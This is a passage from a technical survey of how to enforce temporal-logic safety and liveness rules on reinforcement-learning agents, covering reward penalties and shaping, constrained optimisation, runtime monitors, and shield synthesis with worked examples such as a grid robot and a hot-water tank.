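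This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, only additions of this form are certain to preserve the optimal policy.

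This property is useful for speeding up learning, but it also prevents potential-based shaping from imposing a new constraint. Suppose an engineer tries to discourage violations by assigning a potential of −5 to every product state in which the automaton is in error, and 0 to all others. On the short route, without discounting, the agent loses 5 when it violates the rule and gets the 5 back when the run ends at the goal, where the potential is 0. With discounting, part of the loss is returned earlier, at 0.05 for each step spent in the error state when γ = 0.99. The short route is still worth 9.5 and the safe route 9, so the optimal policy breaks the rule as often as before. To make the loss permanent, the engineer has to leave the final potential at −5 after a violation, which turns the shaping into an ordinary penalty.

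Wiewiora explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* why shaping speeds up learning. A learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its initial Q-values. Shaping works like a first guess about which states are good, which later experience can correct. The best guess would be the optimal value of each state. In one grid in Klassen's slides, where each move succeeds with probability 0.8, the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the expected number of steps remaining.

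An engineer can combine penalties and potentials by first setting a penalty that makes the safe policy optimal. The engineer then adds potentials that are lower close to danger, so that the agent receives a warning before it has broken the rule many times. For simple reward machines, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent could choose the next event, and derive the potentials from the value of each machine state.

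### Limiting the expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps violations separate from the reward. Each violation incurs a cost, and the engineer sets a limit d on the expected total cost. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return within this limit. The engineer decides how much violation is acceptable instead of guessing how large a penalty each violation should carry.

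In the route example, let each violation cost 1 and set d = 0.05. The short route has an expected cost of 0.1, which exceeds d, and the safe route has a cost of 0. The best policy takes each route with probability 1/2. It has an expected return of 9.25 and breaks the rule in one run out of twenty. It satisfies the constraint, although half of all runs take the dangerous route.

Many algorithms for such problems use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty λ that they raise during training while the expected cost is above the limit and lower while it is below. In the example, λ would settle around 5, where the two routes are equally good. The agent always prefers the short route when λ is below 5 and the safe route when it is above. So no fixed penalty makes the half-and-half policy the only best one, and in practice λ may swing around 5 while the agent switches between the routes.

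If d is 0 and costs cannot be negative, the constraint rules out every policy with any chance of a violation. Any higher limit gives a guarantee only in expectation. Goodall and Belardinelli point to a further problem with discounting the costs. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a violation at the start, so a limit of 0.1 would permit a policy that breaks the rule at step 200 in about three runs out of four.

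Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that constrained optimization doesn't guarantee safety while the agent is still learning. They describe an extension by Simão and colleagues that does guarantee it, but this extension requires a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment, which it uses to restrict exploration.

### What finite experience can guarantee

Another method is to make the rule itself the objective and look for the policy most likely to satisfy it, rather than adding a penalty to some other reward. This avoids having to choose the size of a penalty, but *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for most temporal rules no algorithm can guarantee a good result after a finite amount of experience.

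The guarantee they consider is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy must satisfy the rule with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment.

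They prove that a formula of linear temporal logic is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H the first H steps of a run always decide whether the run satisfies it. "No water in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬water is not, because the agent could still enter water after any number of dry steps. Nearly all safety properties of interest are also not finitary, and so not learnable in this sense. This includes the request rule with a deadline, because it applies to an endless sequence of requests.

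The reason is visible in a tiny environment. From state g, the agent can take action a₁ or a₂. One of them leads to a good state h with probability p, and the other leads to a bad state q with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The rule is G ¬q. Always taking the right action satisfies the rule with certainty, and always taking the wrong one eventually breaks it with certainty, however small p is. Until the agent has seen at least one transition out of g, it cannot know which action is which. Yang and colleagues show that it needs at least

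N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of samples is enough for every environment. This holds even for an algorithm that can try any action in any state of a simulator.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this environment with the objective "eventually reach h", for values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. They counted how many samples each algorithm needed before it found a nearly optimal policy in 90% of attempts. As the theorem predicts, the number rose steeply as p fell.

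They discuss several ways around the result. One is to use a finitary objective. If a run lasts only 200 steps and p is one in a million, even the wrong action breaks the rule in only 0.02% of runs, so the agent no longer needs to identify that action. This is often a reasonable description of training in episodes of fixed length, but it doesn't cover a robot that then works for years. Another is to assume more about the environment. An algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues gives a guarantee if the user supplies a lower limit on all transition probabilities, which determines how long the agent has to explore. A third is to accept whatever precision the data allow. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues returns a policy and its ε after a set time, but the ε may be 1, in which case there is no guarantee.

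The remaining option is to change what the rule means. In geometric linear temporal logic, proposed by Littman and colleagues in 2017, each temporal operator expires after a random time. If "always" has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, the rule G ¬water ("always avoid water") covers 100 steps on average. Other methods use a discounted reward that approaches the original objective as the discount factor approaches 1.

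### Eventual discounting

Ordinary discounting can select the wrong policy even when the reward comes directly from the rule's automaton. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) covers objectives that include rules requiring something to happen again and again. A run satisfies such a rule if it visits an accepting state of the automaton infinitely often, so a natural reward is 1 for every visit.

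In their example, action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads, with probability α, to a loop that visits one every step, and otherwise to a dead end. A therefore always satisfies the rule, while B satisfies it only with probability α. The discounted returns are 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, these are about 50 and 60, so the optimal policy chooses B and breaks the rule in 40% of runs.

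Eventual discounting applies γ only at steps where the automaton is in an accepting state, so the time between visits no longer matters. A run that satisfies the rule is worth 1/(1 − γ) however slow it is. In the example, A is now worth 100 and B 60.

For finite environments, Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's probability of satisfying the rule is at most 2m log(1/γ) below the best possible. Here m is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that fail. The bound grows with m because a policy that behaves well for a very long time before it fails is hard to tell from one that never fails. If γ is 0.999 and m is 10, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. If m is 1,000, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee.

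With a safety property, if every safe state counts as accepting, each safe step earns a reward and is discounted, so late violations have little effect on the total. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore apply the method to a cost instead of a reward. A violation costs 1, and the steps before it are not discounted. The expected cost then equals the probability of ever breaking the rule, so the policy with the lowest expected cost is the safest.

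Eventual discounting gives the agent the right objective but does not establish how long the agent must train. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the general problem remains unlearnable in the PAC sense. In their experiments, agents learned to visit some regions repeatedly while avoiding others. In the tasks with continuous states, however, the researchers judged success by looking at the agents' paths because they could not compute the probability that the final policy satisfies the rule.

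### Safety at convergence, and none before

At best, changing the reward yields a policy that is safe once learning has converged, provided that the penalty is high enough and a safe policy exists. De Giacomo and colleagues claim less for their bolts, guaranteeing neither that the agent obeys the rule during training nor that it strictly obeys it afterwards. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a recent method, Automata Constrained Q-learning, whose penalties and shaping make the optimal policy safe at convergence, but without an explicit guarantee of safety during learning.

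The conditions for convergence conflict with safety during training. Q-learning with a table of values converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For the grid robot, this includes walking into the water infinitely often. A common way to explore is to take a random action with a fixed probability, for example 0.1. At that setting, even a robot with perfect Q-values steps forward with probability 0.02 whenever it faces water, since "forward" is one of its five actions. If it faces water ten times per episode, it drowns in about 18% of episodes. Raising the penalty does not change this figure, because the random actions do not depend on the Q-values.

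Exploration can stop after training, but the agent may not have converged by then. Most current applications replace the table with a neural network, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the standard deep version of Q-learning is then not guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy. The engineer therefore has to test the finished policy to find out how often it breaks the rule.

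## Which rules can be enforced by blocking actions

A monitor that blocks actions can stop an agent before it breaks a rule, whereas a penalty comes only afterward. But blocking cannot enforce every rule. Computer security researchers worked out which rules it can enforce on ordinary programs, and their results also apply to learning agents, with some changes for a physical world.

### Monitors that can only halt a run

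In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that check each step of a program just before it happens and halt the program if the step would break a rule. For example, a rule may forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor runs a two-state automaton, which changes state at the first file read. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

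Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has information only about the steps taken so far in a single run. If the next step would break the rule, the monitor must halt the program, even if later steps could repair the violation, because the program might stop before reaching them. It must also detect the violation after finitely many steps. Any rule it enforces is therefore one whose violations happen at a definite step and cannot be undone by later steps.

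In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has received a payment. The monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. A seller who stops acting has not broken a safety property. Similarly, a monitor can keep the grid robot out of the water by freezing it, but that will not get the robot to its goal.

### Soundness and transparency

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares the sequence of actions a program attempts with the sequence the monitor lets through. A monitor is sound if the sequence it lets through always satisfies the rule. It is transparent if, whenever the attempted sequence already satisfies the rule, it leaves that sequence unchanged or replaces it with an equivalent one. For G ¬water, a monitor that freezes the robot at the start is sound but not transparent,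 because it also blocks sequences that avoid water, while never intervening is transparent but unsound, because the robot can still enter water.

This definition of transparency protects only runs that obey the rule throughout. After one bad action, the monitor could replace all later actions, even harmless ones, and still count as transparent. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses a stricter condition, under which the monitor must pass an action unchanged whenever that action, added to what the monitor has let through so far, satisfies the rule. This is close to the minimal interference that designers of enforcers for learning agents usually want.

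### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors can enforce some properties beyond safety if they can do more than halt the program. Their edit automata can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. Such a monitor can store the program's actions while simulating their execution, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable, much as databases handle transactions.

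Suppose a rule requires any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by storing every action until the program attempts the audit, then releasing them all in order. If the program never attempts the audit, the automaton releases nothing, and the empty run satisfies the rule even though the automaton has not made the program perform an audit.

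The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. The monitor releases the actions it has stored each time the run so far satisfies the property, so it eventually releases every action in a valid run. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

The rule that every open file must eventually be closed is not a renewal property. A program could open files 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, and so on. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor would never release anything and would not be transparent. The rule that every request is eventually answered has the same problem when requests overlap.

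Storing actions also works only if the actions can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then see what the program does with the reply. The same problem arises with a robot's moves, because the agent needs the next observation to choose its next action, and that observation depends on whether the robot has really moved.

### When the world does not wait

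Blocking actions cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Halting does work if the limit is a number of program steps instead.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make this precise by dividing events into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

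- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

The monitor can prevent logins, but not failures or the passing of time. It can enforce the first rule because only a login can break it. A tick of the clock breaks the second rule, so a monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce it. With a learning agent, the monitor can prevent the agent's own actions, but not events such as gusts of wind or the moves of other drivers.

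A monitor could enforce the delivery rule if it could make the delivery itself. In a control loop, replacing an action is often the only option, because a car, for example, keeps rolling when it receives no command. Pinisetty and colleagues study enforcers that must output exactly one event at every step, so they may replace an event but may not halt, delay or skip it. Such an enforcer exists if and only if every safe state of the rule's automaton has at least one event that leads to a safe state.

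If a rule fails this test, Pinisetty and colleagues try to repair it by merging every dead end with the error state. This may turn other states into dead ends, so they repeat the procedure until none is left. The result is a stricter rule that can be enforced, unless the procedure also removes the initial state. Such an enforcer adds little computing time. In a simulated pacemaker connected to a faulty heart, it lengthened the average step from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds.

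Their test counts too many rules as enforceable in a physical environment, because it lets the enforcer change the program's inputs as well as its outputs. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run after a high-water signal and must be off after a methane signal, because of the risk of explosion. If both signals come at once, running the pump breaks one rule and leaving it off breaks the other. An enforcer could delete the methane signal before the controller reads it, but the gas would still be there. The enforcer therefore needs a safe action for every input the environment can produce. Georgescu and colleagues start by assuming that the two signals never coincide. If the signals do coincide, their system pauses the agent and weakens the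 assumption, and the rules too if necessary.

A monitor can delay a command to a car, but not the car's motion. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car that must stay more than 10 metres behind the one in front. Its controller issues one command per second. The enforcer uses an automaton that includes equations of motion and allows acceleration only when the gap is at least 100 metres.

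| Time | Event | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | The controller orders acceleration at 98.9 metres | Delays the command to 1.29 s, when the distance reaches 100 metres |
| 5.22 s | The distance falls below 100 metres between two commands | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | The controller orders acceleration at 79 metres | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | The distance is about to leave the range allowed for cruising | Inserts "decelerate" |

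Without the enforcer, the same commands bring the car closer than 10 metres. But accelerating briefly at 79 metres does not by itself break the 10-metre rule. The enforcer is transparent only with respect to the automaton, whose thresholds are much stricter than that rule.

### Rule patterns in WiseML

WiseML, the grid-robot system of Mallozzi and colleagues, enforces rules on an agent that is still learning. Engineers fill in one of four patterns instead of writing temporal formulas from scratch. The patterns come from a catalogue that Dwyer and colleagues based on 555 real specifications. In the patterns, A and B stand for conditions on what the robot perceives and the action it proposes.

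| Pattern | Formula | Use in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | G ¬A | Never move forward into water |
| Universality | G A | The light is always on |
| Precedence | G(¬B W A) | The light comes on before the robot moves through the door |
| Response | G(A → F B) | If the light is off, toggle the switch; if the door is closed, toggle the door |

Each rule also has a context, which determines when it applies. The water rule applies when the robot is near water, and the universality rule applies when the robot detects a light switch. A "meta-monitor" turns each monitor on when its context begins and off when it ends. For each monitor, the engineer sets the rewards and chooses between shaping and enforcing mode. If several monitors reject an action, the replacement has to satisfy all of their rules.

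The universality rule is not strictly enforceable. The light is off at the start, so the rule is already broken when the robot first detects the switch. A monitor cannot have the light turned on until the next step.

*Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018), an earlier proposal for WiseML, describes monitors that predict the effect of each action on an abstract model of the environment. The version used in the experiment instead checks the proposed action against what the robot currently perceives. This is enough for the water rule because only a forward move can take the robot into water. Turning and waiting are always safe, so a safe replacement is available at every step.

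### What the 3,000 runs measured

The 150 random grids came in five sizes, with 30 grids of each. On each grid, Mallozzi and colleagues trained ten agents with WiseML and ten without, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended when the agent converged or reached a step limit, which ranged from 490,000 steps on the smallest grids to 2.25 million on the largest. An agent had converged when it reached the goal in a stable number of steps with a positive average reward and a small prediction error.

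| Grid | Converged with WiseML | Converged without | Average speed-up with WiseML | Average drownings per run without WiseML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 96% | 78% | 46% | 4,484 |
| 9 by 9 | 91% | 48% | 39% | 8,302 |
| 11 by 11 | 81% | 33% | 42% | 5,970 |
| 13 by 13 | 55% | 9% | 41% | 2,664 |
| 15 by 15 | 66% | 2% | 55% | 3,053 |

Given perfect perception, the water rule is very easy to enforce, so the absence of drownings with WiseML only confirms that the software works as intended. It is weak evidence that WiseML can enforce rules that require planning ahead.

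The difference in learning is large and grows with grid size. On the largest grids, 198 of 300 agents converged with WiseML and only 6 of 300 without it. These convergence rates are stronger evidence than the speed-up on the same grids, which is calculated from at most six unmonitored runs because the last two columns of the table include only runs that converged.

Mallozzi and colleagues attribute the faster learning to monitoring combined with reward shaping, but the monitors also did part of the robot's task. The response rules require the robot to *eventually* toggle a switch or a closed door. WiseML enforced them by replacing the robot's action with "toggle" at the next step, so in effect it enforced the safety property G(A → X B) instead of the liveness property G(A → F B). Mallozzi and colleagues justify this by noting that toggling is always possible in these situations.

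To reach the goal, the robot has to turn on the light and open the door. An agent without WiseML must learn by trial that toggling helps and where to do it. An agent with WiseML only has to come across the switch and the door, because the monitor then makes it toggle them. It also gets more practice from each attempt, because drowning no longer ends the episode. The penalty of 0.1 for each violation is a third possible cause of the improvement.

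The experiment cannot separate these causes, because all five rules were in enforcing mode in every monitored run. Measuring the effect of the penalty would require runs in shaping mode alone and runs in which the monitors block actions without changing the reward. Runs that enforced only the water rule would show how much the forced toggling contributed.

### When every remaining action is unsafe

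A monitor that checks one step ahead can fail even if it observes the environment perfectly. The automaton for the bomb rule counts consecutive steps on bombs (q₀, q₁, q₂) and enters the error state at the third. Suppose nine bomb cells form a 3 by 3 block, and the robot can move one cell in any of four directions or wait.

The robot enters the block at the middle of one side, which takes the automaton to q₁. It then proposes to move to the centre. The monitor allows the move because it would take the automaton to q₂, which is a safe state. But the centre and all four neighbouring cells contain bombs, so any action the robot takes next will break the rule. If the monitor requests another proposal from the agent, as WiseML does when the engineer has not specified a replacement action, no proposal will pass.

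The bomb automaton satisfies the condition of Pinisetty and colleagues because a step off the bombs leads from q₂ back to q₀. But from the centre of the block, the robot cannot leave the bombs in one step, so the search for dead ends has to cover product states, which pair a position with an automaton state. The state (centre, q₂) has no safe action and is merged with the error state. The state (edge, q₁) remains because the robot can still turn back or wait there. The corrected monitor blocks the move from the edge to the centre, although this move does not itself break the bomb rule.

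Könighofer and colleagues observe in their 2022 survey that classical enforcement changes a system's behaviour only when the trace would begin to violate the rule, which may be too late for a learning agent. Shields search in advance for states from which a violation is unavoidable.

### Enforcing liveness rules

Blocking actions can keep a charging station within a robot's reach, but it cannot make the robot go there. The shield of Georgescu and colleagues blocks any action that would let the environment trap the agent in a loop that never visits a required state. They prove that, if the environment behaves as assumed, the agent always remains able to satisfy its liveness rules. The shield does not enforce those rules, so the agent may never satisfy them.

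Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce liveness as well, by gradually changing the probabilities with which a trained policy chooses its actions. Their method uses a strategy template, which an algorithm computes from the rule and a graph of the possible transitions. The template contains up to three kinds of instruction:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
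- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often.
- Live groups, which are sets of actions that lead towards a required state. If the agent keeps returning to states where such actions are available, it must keep taking one of them.

Every strategy that follows the template satisfies the rule from any state where the rule can be satisfied. The template thus turns a requirement about the infinite future into instructions for particular states, which the shield can track by counting.

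Let π(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in the current state. The shield replaces it with a weight:

- 0 if a is unsafe
- π(a) − g·n if a is co-live and the agent has taken it n times
- π(a) + g·n if a belongs to a live group and the agent has passed up the group n times since last using it.

The enforcement parameter g controls how fast the pressure grows. The shield scales the weights to add up to 1, sets any probability at or below a threshold θ to zero, and rescales the rest.

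Suppose a robot stays on a cell that earns reward with probability 0.9 and leaves for the charger with probability 0.1. Leaving is the only action in a live group, g is 0.1 and θ is 0.05. After the robot has stayed n times in a row, it leaves with probability (0.1 + 0.1n) / (1 + 0.1n), which is 0.4 after five stays and 0.55 after ten. The chance that it stays ten times in a row is about 1%, compared with 35% without the shield. After 170 stays in a row, the probability of staying would fall to θ and the robot would have to leave. With g = 0.01, the chance of ten stays in a row is about 23%, and the robot would have to leave only after 1,700.

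In practice, this shield also imposes a deadline, as WiseML did with its forced toggling. This shield's deadline is much looser, though, and the user can tighten it during the run, for instance when the battery is low.

Anand and colleagues prove that, if the environment meets certain conditions, a small enough g keeps the expected reward as close to the original as desired. For average reward, one condition is that every state can be reached from every other. In such an environment, a policy that gives every action some probability satisfies the rule without a shield, because it visits the charger infinitely often with probability 1. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the visits are extremely rare in practice. Under these conditions, the benefit of the shield is therefore more frequent visits.

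They tested this on 383 random grids, with a robot that had learned to maximize its average reward and then also had to keep visiting a certain region. Over 100,000 steps, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than one whose policy they had only made more random, and it lost a similar amount of reward. Raising g increased visits and reduced reward, especially when the region was far from the rewarding cells. They did not compare the method with the two most similar shields, whose software was not available. In a second test, on a simulated lunar lander, the craft could already land safely, and the shield guided it to a designated pad. They published recordings of this test but no success rates.

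Enforcing progress is harder when another agent moves at the same time. For example, a robot may need to get through either of two doors while an opponent simultaneously chooses which one to hold shut. If the robot's choice is predictable, the opponent can keep it out forever. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends live groups to such games by requiring the agent to give a positive probability to every action that might succeed against some move of the opponent. A robot that picks a door at random is still outside after n attempts with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it eventually gets through with probability 1, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees success.

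## Shields that look ahead before allowing an action

A shield uses a model of the environment to work out in advance which states leave the agent a guaranteed way to keep the rule, and it allows only actions that lead to those states. It would stop the robot from walking into the middle of the block of bombs and make the car start braking 41 metres from the cliff.

### From circuits to learning agents

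Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced shields for computer hardware. Engineers often cannot prove that a complex circuit always obeys its most important rules, because the circuit has too many possible states to check. Bloem and colleagues therefore add a small second circuit, the shield, which checks each output and corrects it if necessary. An algorithm builds the shield from these rules alone, so the complexity of the main circuit does not matter.

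One example is a controller for traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may take account of sensors, the time of day and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules. The roads must never both have a green light, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other. The researchers planted two rare bugs in a controller and recorded a run. When the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, the shield turned both lights red for one step. When the controller kept the farm road's light green as an emergency vehicle approached, the shield turned that light red too. It left all other outputs unchanged.

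Like the enforcers of Pinisetty and colleagues, the shield cannot halt or delay the system, so it must produce an acceptable output at every step without access to the next input.

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning in 2017 and gave them a model of the environment. The hardware shield has no such model, so it must work even if any input can follow any other. No shield for a water tank could do this, because the tank might be full at one moment and empty at the next.

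After a hardware shield corrects an output, it cannot determine which acceptable output the circuit should have produced, so it tracks every possibility until later outputs settle the question. This can make the construction exponentially large. The shield for a learning agent is simpler because it tracks only the actions that the environment has executed.

### Turning a rule and a model into a game

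The construction starts from two automata, the rule's safety automaton and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a simplified model that includes every behaviour of the real environment that matters to the rule. Like the safety automaton, it reads labels and actions, and it enters its own error state if it reads something the model excludes. It needs no probabilities, and it can be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states.

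An algorithm then builds the shield in five steps:

1. It pairs every state q of the safety automaton with every state m of the abstraction. Each pair g = (q, m) is a state of the game.
2. It defines the moves. The environment chooses the next labels l, the agent responds with an action a, and both automata read l and a and move on. The result is the next game state, δ(g, l, a).
3. It collects in a set W₀ all pairs except those in which the rule's automaton is in error and the abstraction is not.
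4. It repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force the agent out of the set: Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) in Wᵢ}. It stops when a round removes nothing.
5. In each remaining state g, after labels l, it allows exactly the actions a for which δ(g, l, a) is also in the remaining set.

The remaining states form the winning region W. From each of these states, the agent can choose actions that keep the rule satisfied whatever the environment does. This is a safety game, meaning that the agent wins by never entering an unsafe state. The removal must end because the game has finitely many states, and Könighofer and colleagues note that it takes time proportional to the size of the game's graph.

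The game treats the environment as an opponent because the guarantee has to hold for every behaviour that the abstraction includes, however improbable. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, the wind can carry the drone off course on any move. The algorithm first removes cells from which one gust could force a collision, then cells from which two or three gusts in a row could. This shield forbids all of these cells, whereas a shield that tolerates some risk would take into account how likely such gusts are.

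### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that the agent has to learn. The agent controls only the inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and while it is closed, none do. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, with one step per second, the rule is

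G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (X X close ∧ X X X close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (X X open ∧ X X X open)).

In whole litres, the safe levels are 1 to 99. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second, since the smallest inflow equals the largest outflow. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre per second.

Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case nobody draws water, and the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres before the agent can close the valve. Opening the valve at level L is therefore safe only if L + 6 ≤ 99, so the shield must forbid it at any level above 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the level may fall by 3 litres, so closing is safe only if L − 3 ≥ 1, which means L ≥ 4.

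The algorithm finds these limits by removing states, without any valve-specific reasoning. The rule's automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has held that setting for one second, two seconds, or longer. The table lists the levels at which the algorithm removes each kind of state.

| Round | Must stay open 1 more second | Must stay open 2 more seconds | Must stay closed 1 more second | Must stay closed 2 more seconds |
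|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98, 99 | 98, 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 96, 97 | none | 2 |
| 3 | none | none | none | none |

In round 1, the algorithm removes states from which the level could go out of bounds in the next second. In round 2, it removes states from which the system could reach a state removed in round 1 in the next second. For example, if the level is 96 and the valve must stay open for two more seconds, the level may be 98 a second later, when the valve must still stay open for one more second. Round 3 removes nothing, so the algorithm stops, having removed nine states in total.

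Now suppose the agent wants to open the valve at level 94. One second later the level may be 96, with two more seconds to go. The algorithm has removed that state, so the shield blocks the action. From level 93 the worst result is 95, which is still in the winning region. When the valve is free to move, the complete shield is short:

| Valve now | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Closed | Open it at levels up to 93; keep it closed from level 2 upwards |
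| Open | Close it from level 4 upwards; keep it open at levels up to 97 |

Between levels 4 and 93, the agent can take any action, and it can search for the level at which the heater uses the least energy. Six valve states and about a hundred levels give a game with roughly 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues count 602, including one error state and one for observations that contradict the model.

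### Pre-shields and post-shields

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "preemptive", reads the labels and gives the agent the set of allowed actions. A post-shield ("post-posed" in their paper) receives the agent's chosen action a and passes it on if δ(g, l, a) is in the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes another action a′ for which δ(g, l, a′) is in that region. If the agent chooses to open the valve at level 95, a post-shield keeps it closed, while a pre-shield would have offered "keep closed" as the only option. Both then update the game state with the action that the environment executed.

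A post-shield also works with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But when several safe actions are available, the shield has to choose one without information about the task. The basic construction uses an arbitrary fixed replacement. Pranger and Könighofer let the user supply a function that picks the replacement, for example a braking action, the lowest-risk action, or the safe action with the highest Q-value.

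Alshiekh and colleagues leave more of the choice to the agent by letting it rank several actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. Suppose the grid robot has spent two steps on a bomb and proposes, in order, to wait, go north or go east. Waiting would break the bomb rule. If there is a wall to the north, the shield sends the robot east, its third choice.

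### Why the shield is safe and why it cannot be more lenient

The proof that a shielded agent never breaks the rule depends on four premises:

1. The abstraction covers the real environment, so no real run takes it into its error state.
2. The shield reads the correct labels.
3. The run starts in the winning region.
4. The environment executes only actions that the shield has allowed.

By premise 3, the first game state is in W. From any state in W, whatever labels come next, at least one action leads to another state in W, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed the state. The shield can therefore always offer an action. By premises 2 and 4, the next game state is also in W, and the argument repeats at every step. In every state in W, either the rule's automaton is in a safe state or the abstraction is in error. Premise 1 rules out the error, so the rule's automaton stays in its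 safe states throughout the run. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns or how good its policy is.

Premise 3 can fail. If the tank is at level 98 when the agent takes over and the valve must stay open for another two seconds, no shield can guarantee that the tank won't overflow. When no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements if possible.

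The second result is that the shield interferes minimally, meaning that it intervenes only when safety requires it. Suppose the shield blocks action a in state g. Then δ(g, l, a) lies outside W, so the environment can force a violation from there within finitely many steps, using only behaviour that the abstraction includes. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment in which every next observation that the abstraction permits is equally likely. Every permitted finite sequence of observations can occur in this environment, including one that leads to the violation. If the shield allowed a, the rule would therefore be broken with positive probability, whatever the agent did afterwards. The observations so far are consistent with this second environment, so the shield has to block a.

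For the tank, the second environment might raise the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres each second with equal probability while the valve is open. After the valve opens at level 94, the tank overflows only if the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row. The probability of this is 1/27, or about 4%, which is enough to make the block necessary.

The shield is therefore as lenient as the abstraction permits, though it may still block actions that are harmless in reality. If somebody in the house always drew 1 litre per second, the level could rise by at most 3 litres in three seconds, and the agent could safely open the valve at levels up to 96. A shield whose abstraction omitted this would still stop the agent from opening the valve at 94, 95 and 96.

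### When the environment leaves the abstraction

Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres in one second. The abstraction permits a loss of at most 1, so it enters its error state. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting game state a "paradise state", because the agent then counts as having won, whatever it does next. Without this convention, the opponent could win from anywhere by making an impossible move, such as draining the tank in one step, and the winning region would be empty.

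At run time, however, the convention can end protection just when something unexpected has happened. Every action in a paradise state leads to a winning state, so a shield that strictly follows the construction allows every action. After the burst, for example, the agent could close the valve at level 1.

Engineers therefore need to add their own response. For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest available action. Pranger and Könighofer's software automatically allows only the safest action when it finds none within the permitted risk. Georgescu and colleagues' system pauses the agent while repairing its own assumptions. All of these responses require the shield to detect a problem. If a drone's model contains no other aircraft and no label for them, a second drone can fly straight at the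 first without contradicting the model.

### The experiments of 2017

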